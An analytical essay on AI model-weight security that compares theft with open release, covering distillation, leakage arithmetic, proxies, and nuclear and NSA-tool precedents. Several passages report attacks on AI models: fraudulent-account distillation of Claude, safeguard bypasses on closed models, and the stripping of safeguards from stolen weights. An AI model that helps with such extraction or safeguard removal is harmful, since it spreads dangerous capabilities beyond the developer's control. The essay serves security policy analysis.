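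A state with lasting access to a company's models can therefore do more damage than it could with a single open release. This supports the view that companies overrate their secrecy, but it does not show that publishing is harmless. Comparing a single release with years of spying is misleading. A company should compare publishing one model with the theft of that model, and publishing all its models with repeated theft.

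A foothold, unlike publication, can also end. The thief has to get another large file out for each new model. With the limit of 100 gigabytes a day and a 5 per cent daily chance of discovery, the thief has a 24 per cent chance of copying one generation unnoticed and about a 6 per cent chance of copying two in a row. A thief who wants to stay may therefore copy only the most important model.

Banerjee suggests that a thief might get only one chance, because companies would tighten their security after discovering a theft. But he would not be surprised if attackers got many chances, since security is hard. The number of chances depends on whether the developer detects the theft. If the company detects the first theft and removes the intruder, it loses only one model, and the thief's advantage from that model disappears within months. If the company never notices, the thief can renew that advantage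 by stealing each new release.

### Substitutes for stolen weights

Perhaps the most serious objection to valuing delay is that a rival can catch up without stealing the weights. If it can get a comparable model another way in three months, a defence that delays theft by a year gains only three months. In the rule's terms, the time gained is the smaller of *d* and *T*.

Open models are one such route, and the figures above show how quickly they arrive. Another is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, and it helps explain why open models arrive so quickly. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's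 knowledge. The agencies claim that this significantly shortened development times and reduced the cost of training. They also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July.

Some details of this advisory are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI's data puts their releases in August and September 2025. The general claim that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale does not depend on these dates.

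The third route is to steal the know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs eight times as much computing power for the same result. They warn that stolen research insights could "compress years of AI progress". Insights are also harder to guard than weights, since they are in documents and in people's heads, and a limit on outgoing data doesn't stop an employee from explaining an idea in conversation.

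Much of this objection is right for a released model with a lead of about three months. Preventing its theft delays a state by three months at most, so developers should not pay for extreme security on the assumption that it protects a lead of years.

But the same substitutes make theft less attractive. In the earlier example, using a rare software flaw against a well-monitored developer cost a state $81 million in future intelligence. If a six-month head start is worth $100 million to that state, the theft is worthwhile. But if a substitute will be available in three months, the head start is worth only about $50 million, and the state does better to save the flaw and wait. The impossibility argument depends on the state stealing the weights soon and at almost any price, and good substitutes make both less likely.

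Substitutes can also be incomplete. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in 41 tasks the model never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved it in 20 of the 41 on average. In an attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

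The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason for this gap. One plausible mechanism is that American companies block many dangerous requests, so an imitator sees few examples of the model's best hacking. The institutes switched these safeguards off when they tested the American models. A thief with the weights could also remove them and get abilities that distillation had not copied. Weight security therefore delays rivals the most in gaining abilities that a company has but does not sell.

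### Models that nobody outside has seen

The objection from substitutes is weakest for an unreleased model. Outsiders cannot distil a model they can't access, and the estimates of how far open models lag don't cover it. Raschka measured the lag from the day a closed model became public, and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company's unreleased model is three months ahead of the best one it sells, and that one is six months ahead of open models at hacking, someone who stole the unreleased model immediately would have a nine-month head start over open models.

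Anthropic disclosed one such model, called Model 2, in a 2026 risk report. It appears to be stronger than Mythos, the company's most capable model at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. The improvement was noticeable but smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year, so Model 2 is evidence of a private lead, but not a very long one.

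A private lead is worth more if the model speeds up AI research. Suppose a model makes research five times faster, which is Banerjee's hypothetical figure. A state that steals it and has enough chips to use it can do fifteen months of research in three. For each month the developer delays the theft, the state loses four months of extra progress. The lead may last even after open models catch up with the stolen one, because by then the state may have built something better.

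Stolen know-how is still a partial substitute for stolen weights, since the methods behind an unreleased model can leak before the model does. A state that gets only the methods must find the chips and data and train its own version, which gives the developer some of the delay that secure weights would have provided.

Keeping a model private also gives thieves longer to steal it while it is still ahead. A developer that uses a model internally for six months before releasing anything comparable adds six months to its lead, but the weights are on its machines the whole time. An outsider may not know the model exists, but a spy who already has access to the company probably will.

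## How many actors end up with the model

Most of the calculations so far involve a single state that wants the weights. Open release gives the model to that state and everyone else, so the harm it adds depends on whether the danger comes from one powerful holder or from many.

### Two kinds of danger

In his July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei described two "nightmare scenarios". He is mainly concerned that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will pursue goals nobody intended. He had described both scenarios six months earlier in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

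*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had already made a similar distinction. It warned that AI could upset the balance of power between states, and that the spread of AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

The rival-state danger depends on whether a particular government has the model. An army that uses the model to plan operations gains nothing when ten thousand other people get copies, and may lose part of its advantage. The misuse danger grows with the number of holders, because each new holder is another person or group that might attack. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), when many people have access to a dangerous technology, "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation". The paper's example is the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, in which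 five men released a poisonous liquid, hoping to bring about the end of the world.

Amodei called open release irrelevant to the danger from rival states. He was writing about models that authoritarian governments build themselves, but his reasoning also applies to stolen models, because a rival government that has the weights can do nearly the same things with them whether or not anyone else has a copy. An American company's decision to publish still matters, since the rival may not have the weights yet. Amodei does think open weights can make misuse more likely, because they are so hard to control after release.

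Some abilities belong to both categories. A model that finds software flaws can help an army prepare for war and help a gang extort money from hospitals. So a developer has to ask both whether a rival state will get the model and how many other actors will.

### An example with 112 would-be holders

Suppose 112 actors want a model. The chances of theft below are invented, but they follow the order of RAND's attacker categories.

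| Would-be holders | Number | Chance that each steals the model | Expected thieves | Holders after open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top states | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Other capable states | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| Criminal groups | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Total | 112 | | 4.6 | 112 |

If the developer withholds the weights, it can expect 4.6 actors to steal them, so its security keeps the model from about 96 per cent of those who want it. But if the thefts are independent, the probability that both top states fail is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so at least one of them gets the model with a probability of 0.96. After an open release that probability would be 1, so security reduces the rival-state danger by 4 percentage points.

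If security stops criminals but not the strongest states, someone who worries only about those states could fairly call it almost useless, while someone who worries about criminals could call it excellent. Much of the argument over weight security is between people who have different dangers in mind and don't say so.

The figure of 4 points assumes that the two top states are equally dangerous. If only one of them is hostile, withholding lowers the chance that it has the model by 20 points, from 1 to 0.8. The figure also leaves out delay and the resources a state needs for the theft.

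The count of 112 leaves out people who would never try to break into an AI company but could easily download a file. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei, who worries about them in particular, as saying that most individual bad actors are disturbed people, and that the unskilled ones "might have stood to benefit the most from AI". A trained virologist needs less help than an unskilled person, who has practically no chance of stealing frontier weights. Security therefore keeps the model from almost everyone who would gain the most from it.

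Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that people have effective access to a model as large as Kimi K3 only once they also have everything else they need to use it, such as suitable computers. Attackers can rent these, but needing them makes the model harder for casual attackers to use, and renting them gives the rental company a chance to notice.

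### What thieves do with a copy

The example assumes that each thief keeps the model to itself. A state has good reasons to do this. Publishing the weights would give them to its own rivals and, as Banerjee noted, reveal the theft. A state may also fear what others would do with the model. According to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, "all nations have an interest in limiting the AI capabilities of terrorists", since any of them could be the target. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China against AI-designed biological weapons may be possible for the same reason.

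That interest hasn't stopped Chinese companies from publishing strong models. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. A government that stole an American model could let one of these companies train a new model on the stolen model's outputs and publish it. This would spread many of the stolen model's abilities and leave much less evidence than publishing the stolen weights. If a state ever makes a stolen model's abilities public, it will probably do it this way.

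Selling the weights is more tempting for a thief that can't make much use of them. But the first buyer can copy the file and resell it, so the price will fall with each sale. A seller who wants $100 million, the price Banerjee suggested, has to persuade the buyer that few others will get the model. The buyer has no way to check this, because the thief can keep a copy after the sale.

A state that steals a model can share it more safely by running it on its own computers and letting an ally send requests, as AI companies do with their customers. The ally gets help with particular tasks, and the state can cut off access later. So a state that wants a favour from a friendly government has little reason to hand over the weights.

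Criminals have less to lose from publication. A gang that threatens to publish the weights unless the developer pays a ransom has to do so if the developer refuses, or its next victim won't believe the threat. Activists might publish the model immediately.

Criminals have already accessed some model weights, though not those of a frontier developer. In October 2026, intruders got into the development machines of Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for its customers, after a breach at an outside cloud provider on the 23rd. They ran their own jobs on those machines. The company first reported no sign that they had accessed customers' models or data, but on 10 November it disclosed that they had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026).

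One source links the break-in to a trade in stolen access to language models, which can cost a victim up to $100,000 a day in computing charges. If that is right, these criminals mainly wanted something they could resell at once, and the weights were incidental. The case suggests that criminals have some chance of stealing weights, especially those a company has given to a supplier, but it doesn't show that they could take a complete model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

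A thief can also lose control of the weights by accident. Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* distinguishes between a state authorising the transfer of a nuclear device to terrorists and terrorists getting one because the state's security failed. A state that would never give stolen weights to terrorists may still guard them badly, and intelligence services have lost control of secret hacking tools before. The more widely the state uses the model in its army, ministries and companies, the more people it has to trust with it.

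### If one thief lets the model out

Suppose that each thief has a 5 per cent chance of letting the weights leak to everybody, whether on purpose or by accident. A top state then has a 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 per cent chance of both stealing the model and leaking it. The figure is 1 per cent for each of the other capable states and 0.05 per cent for each criminal group. If these events are independent, the chance of a general leak is

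1 − 0.96² × 0.99¹⁰ × 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.21

After a leak, all 112 actors have the model. Leaks therefore contribute about 0.21 × 112 ≈ 23 to the expected number of holders, and cases without a leak add between three and four, for a total of about 27. This average is slightly misleading because the actual number will almost never be near 27. Usually a handful of thieves will have the model, and about one time in five all 112 actors will.

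| Chance that each thief leaks the model | Chance of a general leak | Expected holders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 1% | 4.5% | 9 |
| 5% | 21% | 27 |
| 20% | 62% | 71 |

Onward leakage is a serious problem for the cost-raising argument. If each thief has a 5 per cent chance of leaking the model, withholding keeps it from about three-quarters of would-be holders, compared with 96 per cent if no thief leaks it. If the chance is 20 per cent, withholding keeps it from little more than a third. Nobody has good data on how likely such leaks are for model weights.

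The risk depends heavily on who the thieves are. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that a single research group can take a dangerous step if it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, even if most others disagree. Similarly, whether stolen weights become public depends on the most reckless thief. If ten governments and an activist group all had a model, the activist group could publish the weights even if the governments were careful to keep them secret.

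Banerjee says in a footnote that he isn't concerned about less capable thieves, because states would be "worse and scarier". This is reasonable for the danger from rival states, but weaker thieves are the greater misuse danger if they publish the weights and states keep them secret. In that case, security that stops no state can still prevent most leaks. Suppose that a state would leak stolen weights 2 per cent of the time, and that each criminal or activist group has a 1 per cent chance of stealing the weights and would leak them 30 per cent of the time. The chance of a general leak is then about 31 per cent. If the developer cuts each group's chance of theft to 0.1 per cent and does nothing more against states, the chance of a leak falls to about 10 per cent.

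The head-start rule also applies to leaks, since a leak does little further harm once an equally good open model is available. A thief who loses control of the file only after a long time therefore adds little to the danger of misuse.

### Whether a state would arm its proxies

A state might steal the weights and use them to help terrorists, militias or hackers who act on its behalf. If so, keeping these groups away from the developer's computers would be less useful than it looks.

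Political scientists have studied a similar fear about nuclear weapons. In the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that a state would give terrorists a bomb only if it expected to stay anonymous, and that it could not expect this. They found that investigators had traced 73 per cent of past high-casualty terrorist attacks to the perpetrators, and 97 per cent of attacks in the United States or a major ally that caused moderate or high casualties. Most terrorist groups have only one or two state sponsors, so identifying the group would usually lead to the sponsor.

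This is only partly reassuring about AI. Investigators may identify a group that has released a pathogen without learning that it used an AI model, let alone whose copy. A state also keeps its own copy of a model when it shares the file, whereas giving away a bomb shrinks its arsenal. Lieber and Press were writing about attacks that would bring devastating retaliation. A state that helps a friendly gang steal money or disrupt a company risks much less, so it may well share a stolen model with hackers even if it would never share one with terrorists who have a biological weapon.

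But their argument is also a reason to keep the number of holders small. If only four or five governments and gangs have a model, there are few suspects when a terrorist group uses it. After an open release, the group could have got the model from anyone or downloaded it itself, so a state that gives its proxies the expertise and equipment to use it can deny involvement.

If every top state that steals the model passes it on to five proxies, this adds 1.6 × 5 = 8 holders to the original 4.6. The total of 12.6 is almost three times as large, but still far below 112. Unlike a stranger who downloads the model, these proxies also depend on a state that has something to lose.

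### When a few holders are enough

The number of holders matters less if almost any holder would cause a catastrophe. In the next table, every holder has the same independent chance of causing one before the model becomes obsolete, and thieves don't leak it.

| Chance that each holder causes a catastrophe | Chance of a catastrophe if withheld | Chance of a catastrophe if released |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 11% |
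| 1% | 4.5% | 68% |
| 10% | 37% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

If each holder has a 50 per cent chance of causing the harm, the 4.6 expected thieves already make it likely, and withholding the weights does little good. This supports the claim that beatable security is useless, but it doesn't mean developers might as well publish the weights. A developer that believed its model was this dangerous should not have trained it, or should destroy the weights before anyone can steal them.

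If each actor with the model has a 1 per cent chance of starting a deliberate epidemic, withholding the model reduces the chance of catastrophe from 68 to 4.5 per cent. Including the 5 per cent risk of leakage raises the 4.5 per cent to about 17 per cent, so security still prevents most of the danger. The comparison probably understates the benefit of security in one respect, because it assumes that governments are as likely as terrorist groups to start a deliberate epidemic. If the chance is instead 0.1 per cent for each state and 1 per cent for each criminal group, and nothing leaks, the chance of catastrophe is just over 1 per cent if the model is withheld and 64 per cent if it is released.

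*Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests that even widespread access to a model would not lead straight to disaster. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one. Before AI makes such attackers a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, so an anthrax mailing might kill two people instead of one. The post predicts that governments would then panic and ban open weights, long before anyone could wipe out whole towns. According to the post, this warning might not come, because attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast, but AI-assisted hacking would probably alarm governments anyway.

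A warning like this is much more useful if the dangerous model is still closed. After the first attack, a company can tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model the same day, but a ban on open weights applies only to models that nobody has published yet. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the International AI Safety Report that taking published weights down from platforms can deter many casual users, but motivated people can still get copies elsewhere. They also warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one. The argument from early warnings is reasonable for models that make attackers slightly more capable, but it is a poor reason to publish one that makes them much more capable, because copies would still be available after the ban.

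### Closed models are not fully closed

The example also treats everyone who fails to steal the weights as having no access to the model. But they can often pay to use it, and some will get past its safeguards. A criminal who can use a closed model this way doesn't need to steal it. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made their safeguards harder to bypass but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

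People whom a company bans can also get access through resellers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies bought it from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller opened another. American agencies later described a grey market of such resellers, known as transfer stations. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the Chinese embassy dismissed the agencies' accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

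Through distillation, a company with only limited access to a model can cause something close to a leak. If it trains its own model on Claude's answers and publishes the weights, criminals get some of Claude's abilities without having to steal or trick anything. Anthropic argues that such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing them spreads dangerous abilities beyond any government's control. All three companies it accused of distilling Claude have published weights. The copy may be much weaker than Claude in some areas, as Kimi K3 was at hacking, but nearly as good in others.

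So exclusion is only partial, and a fair count should include people who get dangerous help from the model without having a copy. Suppose that 30 of the 100 criminal groups find a way past the safeguards. About 34 of the 112 actors then have the model or get some dangerous help from it, compared with all 112 after a release. The benefit is much smaller than the original example suggested, but still large.

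Those 30 groups also have less than someone who holds the weights, because the company can still monitor and ban them. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, although MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in all. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A group that depends on access has to return for each new model, and the company can catch it each time.

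In its report on open weights, the NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, accepted that users can get around some safeguards on closed models, but found significantly fewer safeguards on open ones overall. Anyone who removes an open model's safeguards can share the modified version with people who lack the skill to remove them.

Some safeguards survive publication, at least for a while. Many people won't bother to remove them, and a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added after training. They add that stolen weights could pose similar risks to published ones but without any of these precautions, because the developer never prepared the model for release. In the hands of a single holder, a stolen model may therefore be more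 dangerous than a published one. A leak could also weaken the safeguards on the developer's other models, since attackers can study the leaked weights to find flaws in similar models.

### Where the impossibility argument is nearly right

Publishing a model adds very little harm if the only serious danger is that a top state will have it, and if such a state will almost certainly steal it soon and cheaply anyway. The harm from the 4 percentage points in the example may be smaller than the benefit to startups, universities and allies. A model might fit this description if it is good at military logistics or at searching surveillance recordings but of little help to a criminal. In this case, Zuckerberg's argument holds if "no harm" is changed to "not much harm".

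The case is stronger still if the rival already has something just as good. Commey works this out in a model that adds up the benefits and harms of a release over time. When the state has an adequate substitute, its abilities are the same whether the developer publishes or not, so they drop out of the comparison. Publishing with safeguards is then better if

*b* + *h* − *m* > *ρI*

where *b* is the yearly benefit to ordinary users, *h* is the yearly harm that defenders prevent with the model, and *m* is the yearly harm from extra misuse by criminals. *I* is the one-time cost of losing the ability to recall the weights, and *ρ* is the discount rate, which spreads this cost over future years. If *m* and *I* are small, withholding the model mostly deprives defenders of a tool.

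It is easy to forget defenders when counting holders. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may have fewer ways to get a comparable model than an intelligence service. With Commey's invented rates, a sophisticated attacker takes about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and a defender takes about 1.43. A year after release, publication has therefore given the sophisticated attacker about 39 per cent of what it would have given someone with no other source, and the defender about 50 per cent. But an opportunistic criminal with no substitute gets 100 per cent.

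If defenders can find substitutes faster than attackers, publishing the weights helps attackers more. In another of Commey's examples, publication gives a sophisticated attacker 3.7 times as much new ability as it gives a defender. This may be the case for a developer that already provides its closed model cheaply to hospitals and software maintainers, because those defenders have little to gain from the weights.

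Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions: keeping the model closed, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. Keeping it closed was best in 18 per cent of combinations, and publishing it with safeguards was best in 44 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges he chose for the assumptions and are not probabilities, so they don't establish that publishing is usually right. How the results vary with misuse by opportunistic criminals is more informative. Keeping the model closed was best in 2.5 per cent of the cases with the least misuse and in 38 per cent of those with the most.

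Giving the model to defenders first was best in another 31 per cent of the combinations. This policy works only if defenders can install their protections before attackers find a substitute. Commey calculates that if defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year head start gives defenders only an 11 per cent chance of finishing first, and even an unlimited head start would not raise that chance above one in nine.

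Most frontier models don't fit the favourable case neatly, because the same weights contain abilities useful to both armies and terrorists. Unless a developer can separate these abilities, publishing a model's skill in military logistics also means publishing its skill in virology. In his July statement, Amodei cited research by Anthropic and AE Studio, another AI company, on "modular training strategies" that might make open models safer. If developers learn to remove the abilities most useful to small groups before they publish a model, *m* will fall, and the likelihood that a top state would steal the model anyway will become a stronger reason to release it.

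## What stolen nuclear and hacking secrets show

The rates of theft and leakage in the earlier examples were guesses. But foreign governments have obtained other closely guarded secrets, and in some cases historians and security researchers have worked out how long that took, how far the secrets spread and what harm followed.

### The atomic bomb

Ben Horowitz used the atomic bomb as his example of useless secrecy, and the secrecy did fail to keep spies out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had people listening to phone calls and reading mail. Yet his security forces caught no spy at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in *Why spy?* (2015). At least four people there were passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

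Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, did the most damage. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Fuchs also warned that plutonium atoms can split spontaneously, a problem Soviet physicists could not have discovered themselves because they had no plutonium. The first Soviet bomb copied the American design.

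The secrets reached Moscow quickly, but it took years to use them. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible, and a spy got the report to Moscow by October. Nothing happened, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority only after Hiroshima. His scientists first aimed for 1947 but did not test a bomb until August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Americans had taken three and a half years with no design to copy, and no country has ever done it faster, according to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

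Estimates of how much time the spies saved overlap more than one might expect:

- The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress, credited Fuchs and three others with at least 18 months.
- Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, thought spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).
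- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.

The committee was writing during a spy scare and had reason to overstate how much time spying saved, while Soviet physicists wanted credit for their own work and had reason to understate it. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify, because the Soviets independently redid all the work. The American monopoly lasted about 49 months. If spying saved 18 months, the monopoly would otherwise have lasted 67, so the theft shortened it by a little over a quarter. For the range of six months to two years, the reduction is 11 to 33 per cent.

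These figures compare what happened with what would have happened under perfect secrecy. To judge whether leaky secrecy was worth having, we should compare it with publishing everything, and there is less evidence on that. The Soviets had to shut their first plutonium production reactor for a year because of technical problems, and they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The Joint Committee noted that Fuchs knew more about uranium than about plutonium, which would have left a broad gap in Soviet knowledge of reactors unless another spy filled it. Full American reactor plans might have shortened the reactor's year-long shutdown.

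Rules inside Los Alamos also limited what some of the spies could see. Oscar Seborer, an army technician whom historians did not identify as the fourth spy until 2019, officially had access only to what he needed for his job. Carr (2020) concludes in *Oscar Seborer* that he could see a very small fraction of the bomb's secrets, and that what he could have stolen was about as valuable as what David Greenglass, a machinist there, could have stolen. Fuchs had much wider access because he was on the scientific staff.

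The need for materials and industry slowed the Soviets most. According to Gordin, a trust that Groves controlled had 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. By 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. In 1945 a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany. The project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, said this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which may be nearly as much time as Fuchs's spying saved.

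The secrecy was originally aimed at Germany, which never got the British report. German physicists remained unclear about how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needed. But Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that the secrecy worked, since German officials may have had information and not believed it. The Soviet Union is the only government known to have stolen the design. It later helped China's nuclear programme, but in 1959 it withheld a sample bomb it had promised.

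The harm was that Stalin got the bomb sooner. An 18-month delay would have moved the first Soviet test to early 1951, after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have approved that invasion without a bomb, but a short delay could have affected his decision. History Today's reviewer may therefore be too dismissive in thinking that a difference of up to two years seems insignificant beside decades of nuclear confrontation.

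According to Wellerstein, well-informed generals like Groves wanted secrecy to make the bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to build, and thought the expense might put some off altogether. They did not expect secrecy to deny other countries the bomb forever, so Groves would not have accepted Horowitz's test of success. The history supports this cost-raising argument, although most of the cost came from uranium and factories, and much less from secrecy about the design.

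### A. Q. Khan's centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs that eventually reached four countries. From 1972 he worked for a Dutch subcontractor to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Its gas centrifuges spin uranium gas very fast to separate the rare form that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make material for bombs. Khan helped translate documents about the centrifuges. When he left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, he took the designs with him and knew which companies made the parts.

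Pakistan was able to build a bomb about a decade later and tested several in May 1998. Khan's network began selling centrifuge technology to Iran in 1987, and to North Korea and Libya in the 1990s. An intermediary also made an offer to Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap.

The harm differed greatly between the buyers. Iran based its enrichment programme on Khan's designs. North Korea, which could already make plutonium, gained a second way to make bomb material. Libya never got a working enrichment plant and gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments intercepted a ship bringing it centrifuge parts.

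Pakistan's government said that Khan had acted without its authority. Many experts doubt this, because he could hardly have shipped so much equipment without help from officials. Either version gives reason to doubt that a state would keep stolen weights to itself. Either officials approved the sales and the state was willing to spread a dangerous secret for money or favours, or it lost control of the secret to one of its own scientists despite having strong reasons to guard it.

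Security at the Dutch firm kept the designs from most governments, but later transfers increased the number of holders from one to four. This is closer to the earlier example of a state passing a model to a few proxies than to a general leak. The designs also spread slowly, taking twelve years to reach a second country and about two decades to reach Libya. Customers needed machines, parts and advice as well as drawings, so intelligence services had shipments to look for. A seller of stolen weights could, within a few days, send a customer everything except the computers.

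Khan volunteered and had access through a subcontractor, so the original theft did not require the resources of a top intelligence service. He looks like what RAND calls an insider threat, which a developer at SL3 should probably be able to stop. Better controls at one commercial firm could have slowed four nuclear programmes. The case therefore counts against relying on thieves to keep secrets, but it supports having security even if it cannot stop the strongest states.

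### The NSA's hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction hacking tools it had apparently stolen from the NSA. Schneier's *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* dates the theft to 2013. The group released more tools over the following months, and in April 2017 published a large batch that included EternalBlue, a program for breaking into Windows computers over a network.

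About four weeks later, on 12 May, someone released WannaCry, a program that spread between computers using EternalBlue, encrypted their files and demanded payment. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by the British government's spending watchdog, says WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It disrupted 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS) and infected 595 family doctors' practices, according to Tripwire's *WannaCry affected 34% of NHS trusts in England, investigation finds*. The damage would probably have been worse if a researcher had not found and activated a kill switch that evening.

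Another attack, NotPetya, used some of the leaked tools the following month. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack in the billions of dollars, although other researchers put WannaCry's in the hundreds of millions. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. The leak therefore helped not only ordinary criminals but also governments, including one that may have had no other way to get these tools.

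Two Chinese groups had been using related tools before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes one, and *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) describes the other, APT31.

| Who had the tools | Earliest known use | Probable source | Known targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckeye | March 2016 | Rebuilt from captured network traffic | A few organisations in Hong Kong, Belgium and Luxembourg, and targets in the Philippines and Vietnam |
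| APT31 | 2015 | Copied from NSA files | Possibly an American target |
| Anyone, after the release | April 2017 | Downloaded | More than 200,000 computers in WannaCry alone |

Buckeye's case is the closest to a direct comparison between one thief having a secret and the secret being public. Before the Shadow Brokers released DoublePulsar, an NSA program for keeping access to a computer, Buckeye used a version of it. Buckeye broke in through two flaws, and two of the released tools used one of the same flaws. For about a year it attacked a handful of targets, probably to steal information. Once the tools were public, attackers caused more visible disruption in a day than Buckeye is known to have caused in that year.

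Part of this difference comes from the tools and from what investigators can see. Buckeye is not known to have had EternalBlue, and APT31's tool only gave more control to someone who was already inside a computer. Ransomware victims know they have been attacked, but spies try to leave no trace, so Buckeye may have had targets that nobody found. Secrets stolen from one ministry could also matter more than thousands of locked office computers. The comparison is good evidence that publication increases widespread misuse, but much weaker evidence about the danger from a rival state.

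Keeping the tools secret also left Windows users exposed, because Microsoft could not repair flaws it did not know about. The flaw that APT31 used remained open until March 2017, at least two years after the group began exploiting it. Microsoft repaired the flaws behind the most damaging leaked tools that same month, before the April release. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, told trusts in March and April to install the repairs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS and Government to Blame for WannaCry, Says NAO*. Many victims could therefore have protected themselves in time but did not.

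The Shadow Brokers case also suggests that a state might publish stolen weights. Schneier, in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, thinks the group was probably affiliated with the Russian government. Publishing the stolen NSA tools revealed the theft, but the group used an invented name, so this did not prove who the thief was. A state could publish an American company's weights in the same way, to ruin the company's business or embarrass the US government. If the theft was in 2013, though, the thieves waited about three years before publishing anything, and a stolen model that old would probably be worse than the free ones available by then.

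These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often thieves leak what they steal, because thieves who publish are much easier to discover. Itkin and Cohen, for example, could recognise APT31's tool as a copy only because the Shadow Brokers had published the original. Of the three groups known to have had NSA tools, one published them, which is a far higher rate than the 5 per cent in the earlier example. But that count leaves out quiet thieves whose secret never became public, so the true rate is probably lower, though nobody knows by how much.

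### How weights differ from these secrets

The Soviet Union had a good description of the American bomb by 1945 and still needed four years to build one, because a bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium. A thief could probably use stolen model weights much sooner than this history suggests. Weights are a finished product that can run on rented computers, and preparation might take only days or weeks. Almost all the delay therefore has to come from preventing or slowing the theft.

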